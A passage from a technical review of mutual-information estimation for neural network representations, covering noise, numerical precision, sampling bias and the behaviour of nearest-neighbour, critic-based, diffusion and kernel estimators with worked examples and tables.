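where ∇PMI is the gradient of the pointwise mutual information, which measures how quickly the PMI changes when either value in a pair moves slightly. The result comes from writing MI as h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y), where h is differential entropy. Noise increases all three entropies. But it increases the joint entropy fastest, because the joint distribution is sharper than the two separate ones when the variables are dependent.

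For two Gaussians with unit variance and correlation ρ, the average squared gradient is 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²), so the MI initially falls at ρ²/(1 − ρ²) nats per unit of noise variance. This rate is 0.33 when ρ = 0.5 and 49 when ρ = 0.99.

Foresti and colleagues' own example is much more extreme, with ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. The initial rate is then about 500 million nats per unit of variance, and they show the MI collapsing almost as soon as any noise is present. The exact formula for this pair, and for three weaker correlations, gives:

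| Standard deviation of noise in each variable | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.96 | 10.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.96 | 6.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.96 |

Noise of 0.001 has no visible effect on the first three pairs but removes more than a third of the MI from the fourth. Noise of 0.1 reduces the fourth pair's MI to the level the third pair has without noise. MI falls at its initial rate only while the noise is extremely small. If that rate continued, noise of 0.001 would remove 500 nats from the fourth pair, which has only 10.

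Noise starts to matter when it is no longer small compared with the spread of one variable given the other. Foresti and colleagues note that the width of this spread shrinks roughly as e^(−I) as MI grows. For a Gaussian pair with unit variance, the standard deviation of one variable given the other is exactly e^(−I). At 10 nats it is about 0.00005, so noise has to be well below that to leave the MI intact. At 2 nats, noise of 0.01 does little harm.

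The example applies in practice to the diffusion-based estimator, which learns from data with added noise and so never measures the noise-free pair. Lowering the starting noise level reduces the information lost to noise, but the estimator then needs more data.

### Rounding near perfect correlation

Strong dependence also magnifies numerical errors, because the slope of the Gaussian formula with respect to ρ, ρ/(1 − ρ²), grows roughly as e^(2I). Each additional nat of MI therefore multiplies the effect of an error in the correlation by about 7.4. Estimating the MI to within 0.1 nats requires knowing the correlation to within about 0.002 when the MI is 2 nats, 5 × 10⁻⁶ when it is 5 nats, and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when it is 10 nats.

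Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a correlation close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1, where the formula gives infinity. Foresti and colleagues' ceiling of 6.56 nats for single precision, a common 32-bit format, assumes that the largest correlation below 1 falls short of it by one part in a million. The largest single-precision number below 1 is 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, which would put the ceiling at 7.97 nats. Rounding errors can build up over the many additions needed to compute a correlation, so the effective limit may well be lower. But the close match between 6.56 and the level at which their estimates stopped rising is weaker evidence that limited precision was the cause than it appears.

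The ceiling depends on the number format. By the same calculation, it is 18.0 nats in double precision, 3.47 in 16-bit half precision, and 2.43 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format that researchers often use to train and run language models. Converting numbers to double precision before computing the correlation avoids errors in that step but can't restore digits the network has already rounded away.

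These ceilings apply to each pair of coordinates, so the total MI of a wide embedding can be much larger. In Foresti and colleagues' test with 64 pairs, the true MI was 128 nats, or 2 nats per pair, well below the single-precision ceiling. Numerical instability is therefore most serious when a large MI is concentrated in a few directions.

### Comparing layers and models

Adding the same noise to every layer can distort comparisons between layers, because their activations may differ in scale. Suppose that one layer has 768 independent Gaussian activations with a standard deviation of 1, and that the next layer multiplies them by 10. The two layers contain the same information, but if we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, the MI between the clean and noisy activations is 1,772 nats in the first layer and 3,537 in the second. The second value is about twice the first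 only because the activations are larger.

Noise also affects mutual information with the label. If the label shifts a coordinate by ±0.1 in the first layer and by ±1 in the second, adding noise with standard deviation 1 leaves 0.005 nats in the first and 0.337 in the second. Such differences in scale are realistic, since the largest activation in the networks that Chelombiev and colleagues studied could vary by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training.

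One remedy is to make the noise proportional to the scale of the activations, but researchers can define that scale in several ways. If they use the largest activation in a layer, a single extreme coordinate can determine the noise for all the others. When one coordinate is 100 times larger than the rest, noise set to 1% of the largest is as large as a typical activation. An ordinary coordinate then keeps 0.347 nats of mutual information, instead of the 4.605 it would keep with noise at 1% of its own scale.

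Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation avoids this, but it makes the tiny coordinate as large as any other, with values of +1 and −1 however small e was. Adding noise of 0.1 then leaves its MI with the label at almost exactly ln 2. This result is right if later layers amplify the coordinate but misleading if they ignore it. The noise removed the discontinuity, but rescaling restores it, because the measured MI is again the same for every e above zero.

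Nor does a single noise level always give the correct ranking, even when both layers use the same units. Suppose that layer A has 10 independent Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 10, and layer B has 100 with a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of noise | Layer A (nats) | Layer B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 34.7 |
| 0.1 | 46.1 | 230.8 |

Layer A has more information at a noise level of 3, and layer B has more at 1 and below. All six numbers are correct, and the ranking changes because layer A has a few strong coordinates that remain informative under heavy noise, while layer B has many weak ones that contribute only when the noise is low. Which layer carries more information therefore depends on the noise level. Researchers can at least show whether a ranking depends on that choice by reporting results over a range of noise levels.

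### When a noise level is meaningful

MI measured with added noise can still be meaningful. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) defends it even for networks whose own MI is infinite. The paper points out that binning a network's activations or adding noise to them in effect computes the MI of a second network, a binned or noisy version of the first. It argues that this is theoretically valid, and that MI-based bounds on generalization can still apply to the original network through the second one.

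That defense is convincing for the paper's purpose, but it doesn't settle which noise level a researcher should choose. Two noisy versions of the same network can have very different MI, as the 768-coordinate example shows. A good test is whether the noisy version still behaves like the original. In the digit classifiers that Goldfeld and colleagues trained with noise, errors barely changed at a noise level of 0.1 but rose more than fortyfold at 0.5. Of these two levels, only 0.1 gives an MI measurement that describes a network performing about as well as the original.

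When noise is part of the system being studied, the researcher can measure its level instead of choosing one. In a radio link, for example, the MI at the channel's noise level limits how much information the receiver can get. The same reasoning applies to a network that runs with random noise in its activations, or to an embedding that a system compresses before storing it.

Numerical precision sets another natural limit. Suppose that a network runs in bfloat16 and that one activation should be 5.01 for questions and 4.99 for statements. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 numbers are 0.03125 apart, so both values round to 5. The activation's MI with the label is then zero, whereas in single precision it would be ln 2. Rounding to bfloat16 before measuring MI is therefore not arbitrary for this network, because no later layer receives the lost digits.

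This rounding also adapts to scale, because the gaps between floating-point numbers grow roughly in proportion to their size. Multiplying a layer by a power of two leaves the rounded MI unchanged, as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. Even a tiny coordinate centred on zero survives rounding, since +0.000001 and −0.000001 remain different numbers in bfloat16. If a later layer adds the coordinate to an activation near 5 and rounds the sum, the difference disappears. Numerical precision thus limits the information each stored activation can carry, but the operations that follow determine whether the rest of the network can use it.

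## Bias, variance and sample size in high dimensions

The simplest way to estimate MI from a finite sample is the plug-in method, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula for MI. As the two-coin example showed, the average estimate is above zero even when the variables are independent. A single estimate is zero only if every combination of values occurs exactly as often as the variables' separate frequencies predict, which rarely happens by chance in larger samples.

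### Binned data

Suppose that one variable has r bins, the other has c, and the sample contains N independent examples. The bias in the MI comes from biases in the entropies:

1. If a bin has true probability p, its observed frequency varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. The bin contributes −p ln p to the entropy. This function curves downward, with second derivative −1/p, so the variation lowers its average by about (1 − p)/(2N).
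3. Summing over r bins gives an entropy that is too low by (r − 1)/(2N). The same argument gives (c − 1)/(2N) for the other variable and (rc − 1)/(2N) for the joint table, which has rc cells.
4. MI is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), so its bias is (rc − 1 − (r − 1) − (c − 1))/(2N) = (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N).

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves this result and shows that the remaining error shrinks faster than 1/N. The formula requires a nonzero probability in every cell and enough examples to fill the table. If some combinations are missing from the data, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (r − 1)(c − 1) with an effective number of degrees of freedom.

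With eight bins per variable and 150 examples, the first-order formula predicts an average estimate of 49/300, or about 0.16 nats, for independent variables. This is too low because the table has 64 cells, which get an average of only 2.3 examples each. The exact average is 0.19 nats if all eight values of each variable are equally likely. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* explains that the higher-order terms are all positive, so a correction based on the leading terms tends to leave a small upward error.

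Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) used these numbers of bins and examples in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* to look for groups of AI agents whose internal states depend more on each other than on the states of other agents. They trained twelve small networks on a coordination game and recorded their hidden activations over 150 episodes. They then sorted each activation into one of eight equal-width bins and averaged the MI over randomly chosen pairs of neurons. Averaging over neuron pairs reduces random variation but leaves the bias, because every pair has it. The paper describes no shuffled baseline or other bias correction.

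This doesn't necessarily undermine the reported groups, because the method uses the ratio of MI within groups to MI between them, and a constant bias added to both pulls that ratio towards 1. If the true values were 0.10 and 0.02 nats, the ratio would be 5, but adding 0.16 to both would reduce it to 1.4. The bias would tend to hide groups rather than create them. In a control experiment, the ratio was 1.01 when agents trained separately to give the same answers received unrelated inputs.

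But the bias may differ between pairs. It depends on how many bins receive data, as *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* points out. Each agent in the coordination game can receive only 16 different inputs, so some neurons may fill fewer than eight bins and have a bias below 0.16 nats. An agent whose neurons fill more bins could appear more strongly connected to every other agent.

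The bias matters more for absolute values. Berg and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, treating the names of four people in a prompt as the agents. With 200 prompts and eight equally filled bins, the expected bias is 0.12 nats per pair, or 0.74 nats summed over the six pairs. When the prompts described a single team, the total MI was 1.13. The paper doesn't give the unit, but if it is nats, about 65% of that total could be bias.

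In *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?*, Berman, Kao and colleagues (2026) subtracted a baseline when they compared dependence in quantum measurements with dependence in text. They shuffled one variable to break the pairing, recomputed the mutual information, and subtracted the average over many shuffles from the original estimate. They kept negative results because replacing them with zero would have introduced a new upward bias.

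A shuffled baseline can overcorrect when the dependence is strong. Suppose X takes eight equally likely values, Y is an exact copy of X, and there are 150 examples. The plug-in estimate averages 2.056 nats, only 0.023 below the true 2.079, because just eight of the 64 cells of the joint table can contain data. Shuffling spreads the examples over all 64 cells and gives a baseline of 0.19 nats. Subtracting it reduces the estimate to about 1.87. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* reports that subtracting a shuffled estimate also led to a severe underestimate in simulated neural recordings.

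### Gaussian estimates

For Gaussian vectors, researchers can avoid bins by computing MI from covariance matrices, which record how each pair of coordinates varies together:

Î = ½ (ln|S_X| + ln|S_Y| − ln|S_XY|)

Here |S| is the determinant of a sample covariance matrix, a measure of the volume over which a vector spreads. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) traces the bias to the fact that the logarithm is concave. On average, the log-determinant of a sample covariance matrix is too low, and the error grows with the number of dimensions. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) expresses the error through terms of the form ln(1 − k/N), where k runs from 1 to the number of dimensions d. When d is much smaller than N, the terms add up to about −d(d + 1)/(2N). The joint matrix has d_X + d_Y dimensions, so the bias in the MI is

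[(d_X + d_Y)(d_X + d_Y + 1) − d_X(d_X + 1) − d_Y(d_Y + 1)] / (4N) = d_X d_Y / (2N)

With 10,000 examples of a 768-dimensional embedding and an independent 10-dimensional target, such as ten numerical properties of a sentence, the formula gives 7,680/20,000, or about 0.38 nats. The full sum of logarithms gives 0.40 nats.

The bias is a form of overfitting, and linear regression explains its size. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 examples, a regression can fit about 7.7% of the variance in any unrelated target by chance. This corresponds to −½ ln(1 − 0.077) = 0.04 nats per target, or 0.40 nats for ten targets.

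| Width of embedding | Width of target | Examples | First-order bias (nats) | Bias from the full sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 768 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 768 | 768 | 10,000 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

The bias is quadratic in the number of dimensions, as *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) notes, so it is much larger for two embeddings than for an embedding and a small target. The first-order formula fails when N is not much larger than d_X + d_Y. With 778 examples or fewer, the joint covariance matrix for the first three rows has a determinant of zero, so the estimated MI is infinite.

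Comparisons between models can also go wrong. Suppose neither a 768-dimensional embedding nor a 1,024-dimensional one carries any information about the target. With 10,000 examples, the wider embedding will appear to carry 0.14 nats more. Repeating the measurement would not expose the error, because every sample would give nearly the same wrong answer. In the 768-dimensional example, the standard deviation between samples is only about 0.006 nats.

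For Gaussian data, the bias can be corrected exactly. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* points out that the correction doesn't require knowing the true covariance, so it works equally well for dependent and independent variables. It assumes that the observations are Gaussian and independent of one another. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, and if both the embedding and the target barely change within a passage, 10,000 tokens from 500 passages provide closer to 500 independent examples than 10,000. For data that are not Gaussian, the formula can also miss nonlinear dependence entirely, and correcting the bias doesn't recover it.

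### Neighbours and densities in high dimensions

Methods that make fewer assumptions need far more data. A histogram with eight bins for each of ten coordinates has more than a billion cells. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* argues more generally that if each coordinate has a range A and the smallest feature of the joint density has size a, the number of samples N must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the total number of dimensions of X and Y. The paper adds that many methods break down when K exceeds about ten.

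Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between examples instead of fixed bins. In two dimensions, if the coordinates are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are about 1.8 apart on average. Among 10,000 such points, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.02 away, which is close enough to reflect the local density.

In 768 dimensions, the average distance between two random points is 39, with a standard deviation of only 1, because the distance combines hundreds of independent differences that average out. The nearest of 10,000 points is still about 36 away, and typically differs from the original point by 1.3 standard deviations in each coordinate, compared with 1.4 for a random point. The nearest neighbour is therefore barely more similar to the original point in any particular coordinate than a random point is.

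Density estimates have the same problem. A simple estimate divides the number of examples in a region by the region's volume, which grows as the 768th power of its radius. Changing the radius by 1% changes the logarithm of the volume by 7.6 nats. An MI estimate built from such densities is a difference between very large numbers, each with a very large error.

Nuisance dimensions tend to push nearest-neighbour estimates down. Suppose that two 768-dimensional embeddings share one coordinate and that the other 767 in each are independent noise. Within either embedding, two examples with the same value of the shared coordinate have an average squared distance of 1,534, compared with 1,536 for a random pair, while the standard deviation of the squared distances is about 78. The noise therefore determines which examples are neighbours, and examples that are close in one embedding are hardly more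 likely than chance to be close in the other. As a result, the estimate is near zero even if the true MI is large. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of interstellar gas clouds, found substantial bias in a nearest-neighbour estimator when it combined several variables, and warned that small samples can cause significant underestimates.

The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how well an estimator works. In tests by Foresti and colleagues on pairs of images from the same class, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats on 16-dimensional embeddings. Another, WKL, had an error equal to the true MI at every level from 0 to 2.3 nats, as it would if it always returned zero. KSG probably did well because the embeddings came from a trained image classifier, which tends to put images of the same class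 close together. Neither estimator finished within the time limit at 512 dimensions.

Overfitting pushes other estimates up. A flexible critic can memorize which examples belong together and give every true pair in its training data a high score, even when the variables are independent. If the researcher computes the MI from the same data, the estimate rises as the critic memorizes more pairs. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* notes that published tests often give the critic a fresh batch of data at every training step, which prevents memorization and makes the method look better than it would on a fixed dataset. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators based on generative models also tended to overestimate MI when data were scarce.

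### How much information a sample can guarantee

Researchers often report a lower bound on MI instead of an estimate, so that they can say the true value is at least as large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such guarantees have a limit. Their theorem considers any procedure B that takes N samples and returns a number. It has two parts:

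- **Assumption:** For every possible distribution of X and Y, B is no greater than the true MI with probability at least 0.99.
- **Conclusion:** For any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is no greater than 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96.

With 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats. To guarantee 100 nats, a researcher would need about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof works because very different distributions can produce samples that look the same. Suppose that Y is an exact copy of X and that a sample of 1,000 pairs contains no repeated values. If X has 10 million equally likely values, such a sample occurs 95% of the time, and the MI is 16.1 nats. If X has a trillion equally likely values, repeats are even rarer, and the MI is 27.6 nats. A procedure that returned more than 16.1 nats for every sample without repeats would be wrong 95% of the time for the first distribution.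 A reliable procedure must therefore return 16.1 nats or less for such samples, even when they come from the second distribution.

The theorem applies to all methods, including critic-based ones. The paper that introduced MINE, a critic-based estimator, claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a mistake in the paper's proof.

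But the theorem limits only guaranteed bounds on MI. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose estimating MI as the difference between two estimated entropies. This estimator guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound, but they argue that it can still measure large MI from a feasible number of samples.

The limit also doesn't apply to methods that assume a particular structure. For example, 64 independent pairs of Gaussian variables with 2 nats of mutual information each have 128 nats in total. If the researcher knows that the data are Gaussian, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate this total with a standard error of about 0.08 nats after correcting the bias. By the theorem, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can guarantee at most 23.4 nats from the same sample. The Gaussian estimate is more informative only because of its assumption, and it will be wrong if the data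 aren't Gaussian.

The theorem also does not explain why retraining a critic on the same data changes the estimate. That change comes from randomness in training, and the theorem's probabilities cover only the random choice of samples.

For many interpretability studies, the limit is irrelevant. An embedding can carry at most 2.3 nats about a label with ten equally common classes, while the limit for 50 samples is 12.8 nats, so the limit can't explain an estimate that is far too low.

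### Variance that grows with mutual information

Some critic-based estimators have a further problem when MI is large. They average the density ratio, r = e^PMI, over re-paired examples. With a perfect critic, the true average is 1, but a sample average can be far from it. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that this sample average has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n, where n is the number of re-paired examples and I is the true MI.

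The variance of r over re-paired examples is the average of r² minus 1. That average of r² equals the average of r over true pairs, because r is the probability of a pair among true pairs divided by its probability among re-paired examples. Since r is the exponential of the PMI, its average over true pairs is at least the exponential of the average PMI, which is e^I. The variance is therefore at least e^I − 1.

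| True MI (nats) | Minimum standard deviation with 1,000 re-paired examples | Re-paired examples needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | At least 172 |
| 2 | 0.08 | At least 639 |
| 5 | 0.38 | At least 14,700 |
| 10 | 4.7 | At least 2.2 million |

The actual variance can be much larger than these lower bounds. For a Gaussian pair, it is (e^(2I) − 1)/n, so when I is 5 nats and n is 1,000 re-paired examples, the standard deviation is 4.7.

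If X takes 22,026 equally likely values and Y copies X, their MI is 10 nats. A re-paired example has r = 22,026 if its values happen to match and 0 otherwise. The NWJ estimator adds 1 to the average PMI of true pairs and subtracts the average r of re-paired examples. With 1,000 re-paired examples, there is a 96% chance that none match, which makes the estimate 11 nats. If one matches, the estimate is −11 nats. Over many samples the estimates average to the correct 10 nats, but each one is off by at least 1 nat.

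The result assumes that the critic has learned the true density ratio and that the variance of that ratio is finite. For NWJ, the bound holds for any number of examples, but for MINE, Song and Ermon proved it only in the limit of many examples. An imperfect critic can give estimates with less variance but more bias. InfoNCE, another critic-based estimator, also has low variance, but its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats for batches of 128.

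The effect is modest for labels with few classes. If an embedding perfectly identifies one of ten equally common classes, the standard deviation of the average of r is 0.095 with 1,000 re-paired examples. The effect is much larger for the MI between two wide embeddings, which can be tens or hundreds of nats.

### When the distribution itself is difficult

Foresti and colleagues give two examples of distributions that are hard for almost any estimator. In the first, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y labels which of n equal intervals contains X. The MI is ln n. A sample needs at least n examples to include every label, and n grows exponentially with the MI. With 22,026 intervals, the true MI is 10 nats, but the plug-in entropy of Y from 1,000 examples cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

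They also say that ln N limits every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution. This claim is stronger than the McAllester–Stratos theorem, which covers only procedures that guarantee a lower bound. The example doesn't prove the claim, but it does show how much an assumption can help. A researcher who knows that the intervals are equally likely can count repeated labels. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 23 matching pairs, enough to estimate ln n to within about 0.2 nats.

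Their second example has a small MI and a very uneven PMI. Suppose X and Y take the same default value 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, X takes one of a million rare values and Y copies it. The PMI is 0.01 nats for the default value and 18.4 for a rare one, so the MI is 0.19 nats and the standard deviation of the PMI is 1.8. The average of 100 exact PMI values would typically be off by 0.18 nats, almost as much as the MI. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no rare values, in which case the average is 0.01 nats.

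This variance comes from the true pairs, whereas the variance in Song and Ermon's theorem comes from the re-paired ones. A distribution can have one problem without the other. For a Gaussian pair, the standard deviation of the PMI never exceeds 1, however large the MI, so its average over true pairs is easy to estimate even when the average of r over re-paired examples is too unstable to use.

In practice, uneven PMI can also bias estimates. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators usually failed to learn the most variable parts of such distributions. Text has many rare words and names, so a few unusual examples may account for much of the information an embedding carries about other parts of a passage. An estimator that misses these examples could give consistently low values across runs.

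## How the choice of estimator changes the answer

Different estimators can return very different values for the same kind of data. In one test, Foresti and colleagues generated four independent pairs of Gaussian variables with a total MI of 8 nats, and ran several estimators on samples of different sizes. The average estimates over ten runs, in nats, were:

| Estimator | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
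|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG (nearest neighbours) | 3.35 | 5.16 | 6.55 | 7.38 |
| InfoNCE (critic) | 5.09 | 5.80 | 5.94 | 5.95 |
| NWJ (critic) | 5.05 | 5.71 | 5.72 | 5.71 |
| MINE (critic) | 6.22 | 6.71 | 6.76 | 6.66 |
| MINDE-J (diffusion) | 46.75 | 14.27 | 8.05 | 7.82 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion) | 360.22 | 28.90 | 8.12 | 7.81 |

Most of these errors are bias rather than random variation. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.03 nats for KSG and InfoNCE, and 1.4 nats for MINDE-C. More data made KSG and the diffusion-based estimators more accurate, but the critic-based ones stopped improving 1.3 to 2.3 nats below the true value.

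### Nearest neighbours

KSG takes its name from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It works as follows:

1. For each example, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. The distance between two examples is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
2. Count the other examples that are closer than this in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y).
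3. Average over all N examples:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are strongly dependent, examples that are close in X are usually close in Y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. Kraskov and colleagues found that for independent variables the estimate is zero, apart from statistical fluctuations.

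The main tuning choice is k. One of the two counts is always at least k and the other at least k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1). With 10,000 examples, this ceiling is 8.79 nats for k = 1, 7.50 for k = 5 and 6.19 for k = 20. A larger k reduces variance by averaging over more neighbours, but it makes strong dependence harder to measure. In Foresti and colleagues' tests, KSG had its lowest average error at k = 1 on every distribution. On Gaussian data, the error rose from 1.80 nats at k = 1 to 2.85 at k = 20.

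### Critics

A critic gives each pair a score T(x, y). The three main critic-based estimators turn the scores into an MI estimate in different ways:

- **MINE:** the average of T over true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over re-paired examples. This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula, the same one that explains why MI can't jump up at a limit.
- **NWJ:** the average of T over true pairs, minus the average of e^(T−1) over re-paired examples.
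- **InfoNCE:** ln K plus the average of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ], where K is the batch size and the sum covers every y in the batch.

With exact averages, none of these can exceed the true MI, so training adjusts the critic to make the value as high as possible.

For the same critic and the same examples, NWJ never gives a higher value than MINE, because ln a is never greater than a/e, where a is the average of the exponentiated scores over independently drawn pairs. The gap can be large if the scores are all too high or too low. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change MINE, but it lowers NWJ by e − 2, or about 0.72 nats, if the critic was perfect before. This may be why NWJ's error was at least as large as MINE's in all of Foresti and colleagues' image tests.

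InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K because the fraction inside its logarithm is at most 1. An estimate of 10 nats would require a batch of at least 22,026 examples. A critic that takes x and y together would then have to score all 485 million combinations at every training step. On raw images, Foresti and colleagues could not run InfoNCE with reasonably large batches within their time limit. A critic takes less computation if it computes one vector for each x and one for each y, then scores a pair by combining its two vectors.

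Song and Ermon proposed SMILE to reduce the variance of MINE. SMILE uses the same formula as MINE but clips e^T for re-paired examples to the range from e^(−τ) to e^τ, where the researcher chooses τ. Clipping prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the average, but it removes the guarantee that the estimate stays below the true MI.

In the earlier example, Y copies one of 22,026 equally likely values of X, the MI is 10 nats, and the critic is perfect. Usually none of the 1,000 re-paired examples match, so MINE takes the logarithm of zero and returns infinity. SMILE with τ = 5 returns 15 nats in that case and 11.9 if one example matches. Its estimates vary much less than NWJ's, which were 11 and −11 nats in the same two cases. But even with unlimited re-paired examples, SMILE would return 14.3 nats instead of 10.

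### Generative models

Generative estimators model the data's distribution instead of learning to tell true pairs from re-paired ones. Some use normalizing flows, which are neural networks that apply a one-to-one map. One flow transforms X and another transforms Y until each is approximately Gaussian. The true MI stays the same because both maps are one-to-one. The simplest version, 𝒩-MIENF, then estimates MI with the covariance formula for Gaussian vectors.

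Making X and Y Gaussian separately doesn't make them jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be Gaussian and let Y be X with its sign flipped at random half the time. Both are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, so the covariance formula gives an MI of zero. But X determines the magnitude of Y exactly, so the true MI is infinite. More generally, if the flows make each variable exactly Gaussian, the formula gives the lowest MI compatible with their covariances, so this method tends to underestimate MI.

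MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Such a model estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy value becomes more probable fastest. If Y carries information about X, knowing Y changes the score of a noisy X. MINDE-C adds up the squared change over all noise levels:

I(X;Y) = ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖s(x_t | y) − s(x_t)‖² dt

Here x_t is X with noise added up to time t, g(t) controls how quickly the noise grows, and s is the score, with or without conditioning on Y. MINDE-J instead adds noise to both variables and models them jointly, so it has to learn a score with more dimensions.

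MINDE can overestimate so badly on small samples because it squares the difference between two learned scores. When X and Y are independent, the true scores are identical and the integral should be zero. Any difference between the learned scores is then an error, and squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. With independent variables, MINDE-C's error was at most 0.06 nats on most of Foresti and colleagues' synthetic distributions, but 1.77 nats on one with heavy tails.

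### Kernel measures as stand-ins

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Qian and colleagues applied to reasoning tokens, measures dependence but isn't an estimate of MI. It is high when examples that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y. The usual similarity measure is a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two examples and σ is the bandwidth. The researcher computes a matrix K of similarities in X and a matrix L of similarities in Y, and then

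HSIC = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

where n is the number of examples, H subtracts row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With a Gaussian kernel, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. It has no unit, and its size depends on σ.

Changing the bandwidth can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that half the sentences in a dataset are questions. Activation A is +1 or −1 and matches the sentence type 80% of the time. Activation B is +0.1 or −0.1 and always matches. If we code the sentence type as ±1 and give it a bandwidth of 1, the exact values are:

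| Activation | MI (nats) | HSIC, activation bandwidth 1 | HSIC, activation bandwidth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.193 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.004 | 0.187 |

At a bandwidth of 1, HSIC is about 16 times higher for the less informative activation than for B, whose two values are so close together that the kernel barely distinguishes them. This sensitivity to scale also makes HSIC more stable than MI, because HSIC falls smoothly as a coordinate shrinks to zero, while MI stays constant and then drops.

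Researchers often set the bandwidth to the median distance between examples. This keeps a change of scale from affecting the result, but it doesn't solve the problem of high dimensions. With 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, nearly all distances are close to the median of 39, and the median bandwidth gives most pairs a similarity between 0.59 and 0.62. Any real structure can only appear as small differences within that range. With a bandwidth of 1, every example is similar only to itself, and the estimated HSIC is the same for true pairs as for shuffled ones.

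Matrix-based entropy starts from the same kind of similarity matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. The entropy S is ln(Σ λᵢ^α)/(1 − α), where the researcher chooses α. The joint entropy S(X,Y) applies the same formula to the entry-by-entry product of the matrices for X and Y, after rescaling. The stand-in for MI is then S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y).

The bandwidth can completely determine the result, even when the result looks like an MI in nats. If the bandwidth is very large, all examples look alike and all three entropies are zero. If it is very small, the three entropies and the estimated MI all equal ln n. With 1,000 examples, the estimate is then 6.9 nats, even for independent variables. A shuffled baseline would reveal the problem because it would also be 6.9 nats.

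### Testing estimators against known answers

Researchers used to test estimators mainly on Gaussian vectors or pairs of single numbers. Gaussian data are an easy test because the covariance determines the MI. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) argued that this range of tests was too narrow and showed how to construct more varied distributions whose MI is known. Its tests include long-tailed distributions and vectors in which only a few coordinates interact.

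Foresti and colleagues used trained flows to bend Gaussian data into complicated shapes without changing the MI. At a true MI of 5 nats, InfoNCE and MINE had the smallest errors on ordinary Gaussian data, at 0.30 nats, and MINDE-J had the largest, at 1.17. When flows mapped Gaussian variables onto an S-shaped surface, InfoNCE had the largest error, at 3.19 nats, and MINDE-J had the smallest, at 1.51.

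The tests covered image pairs that shared only a class and pairs that shared only their brightness. The table shows the range of average errors, in nats, as the true mutual information varied from 0 to 2.3 in the class tests and from 0 to 5 in the brightness test. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 embeddings, width 16 | CIFAR-10 embeddings, width 512 | MNIST pixels, class | MNIST pixels, brightness |
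|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00–0.01 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| MINE | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.40 | 0.00–2.30 |
| NWJ | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–1.36 | 0.00–3.49 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00–0.03 | Timed out | Timed out |
| MINDE-C | 0.07–0.23 | Unstable | 0.06–0.51 | 0.02–1.38 |
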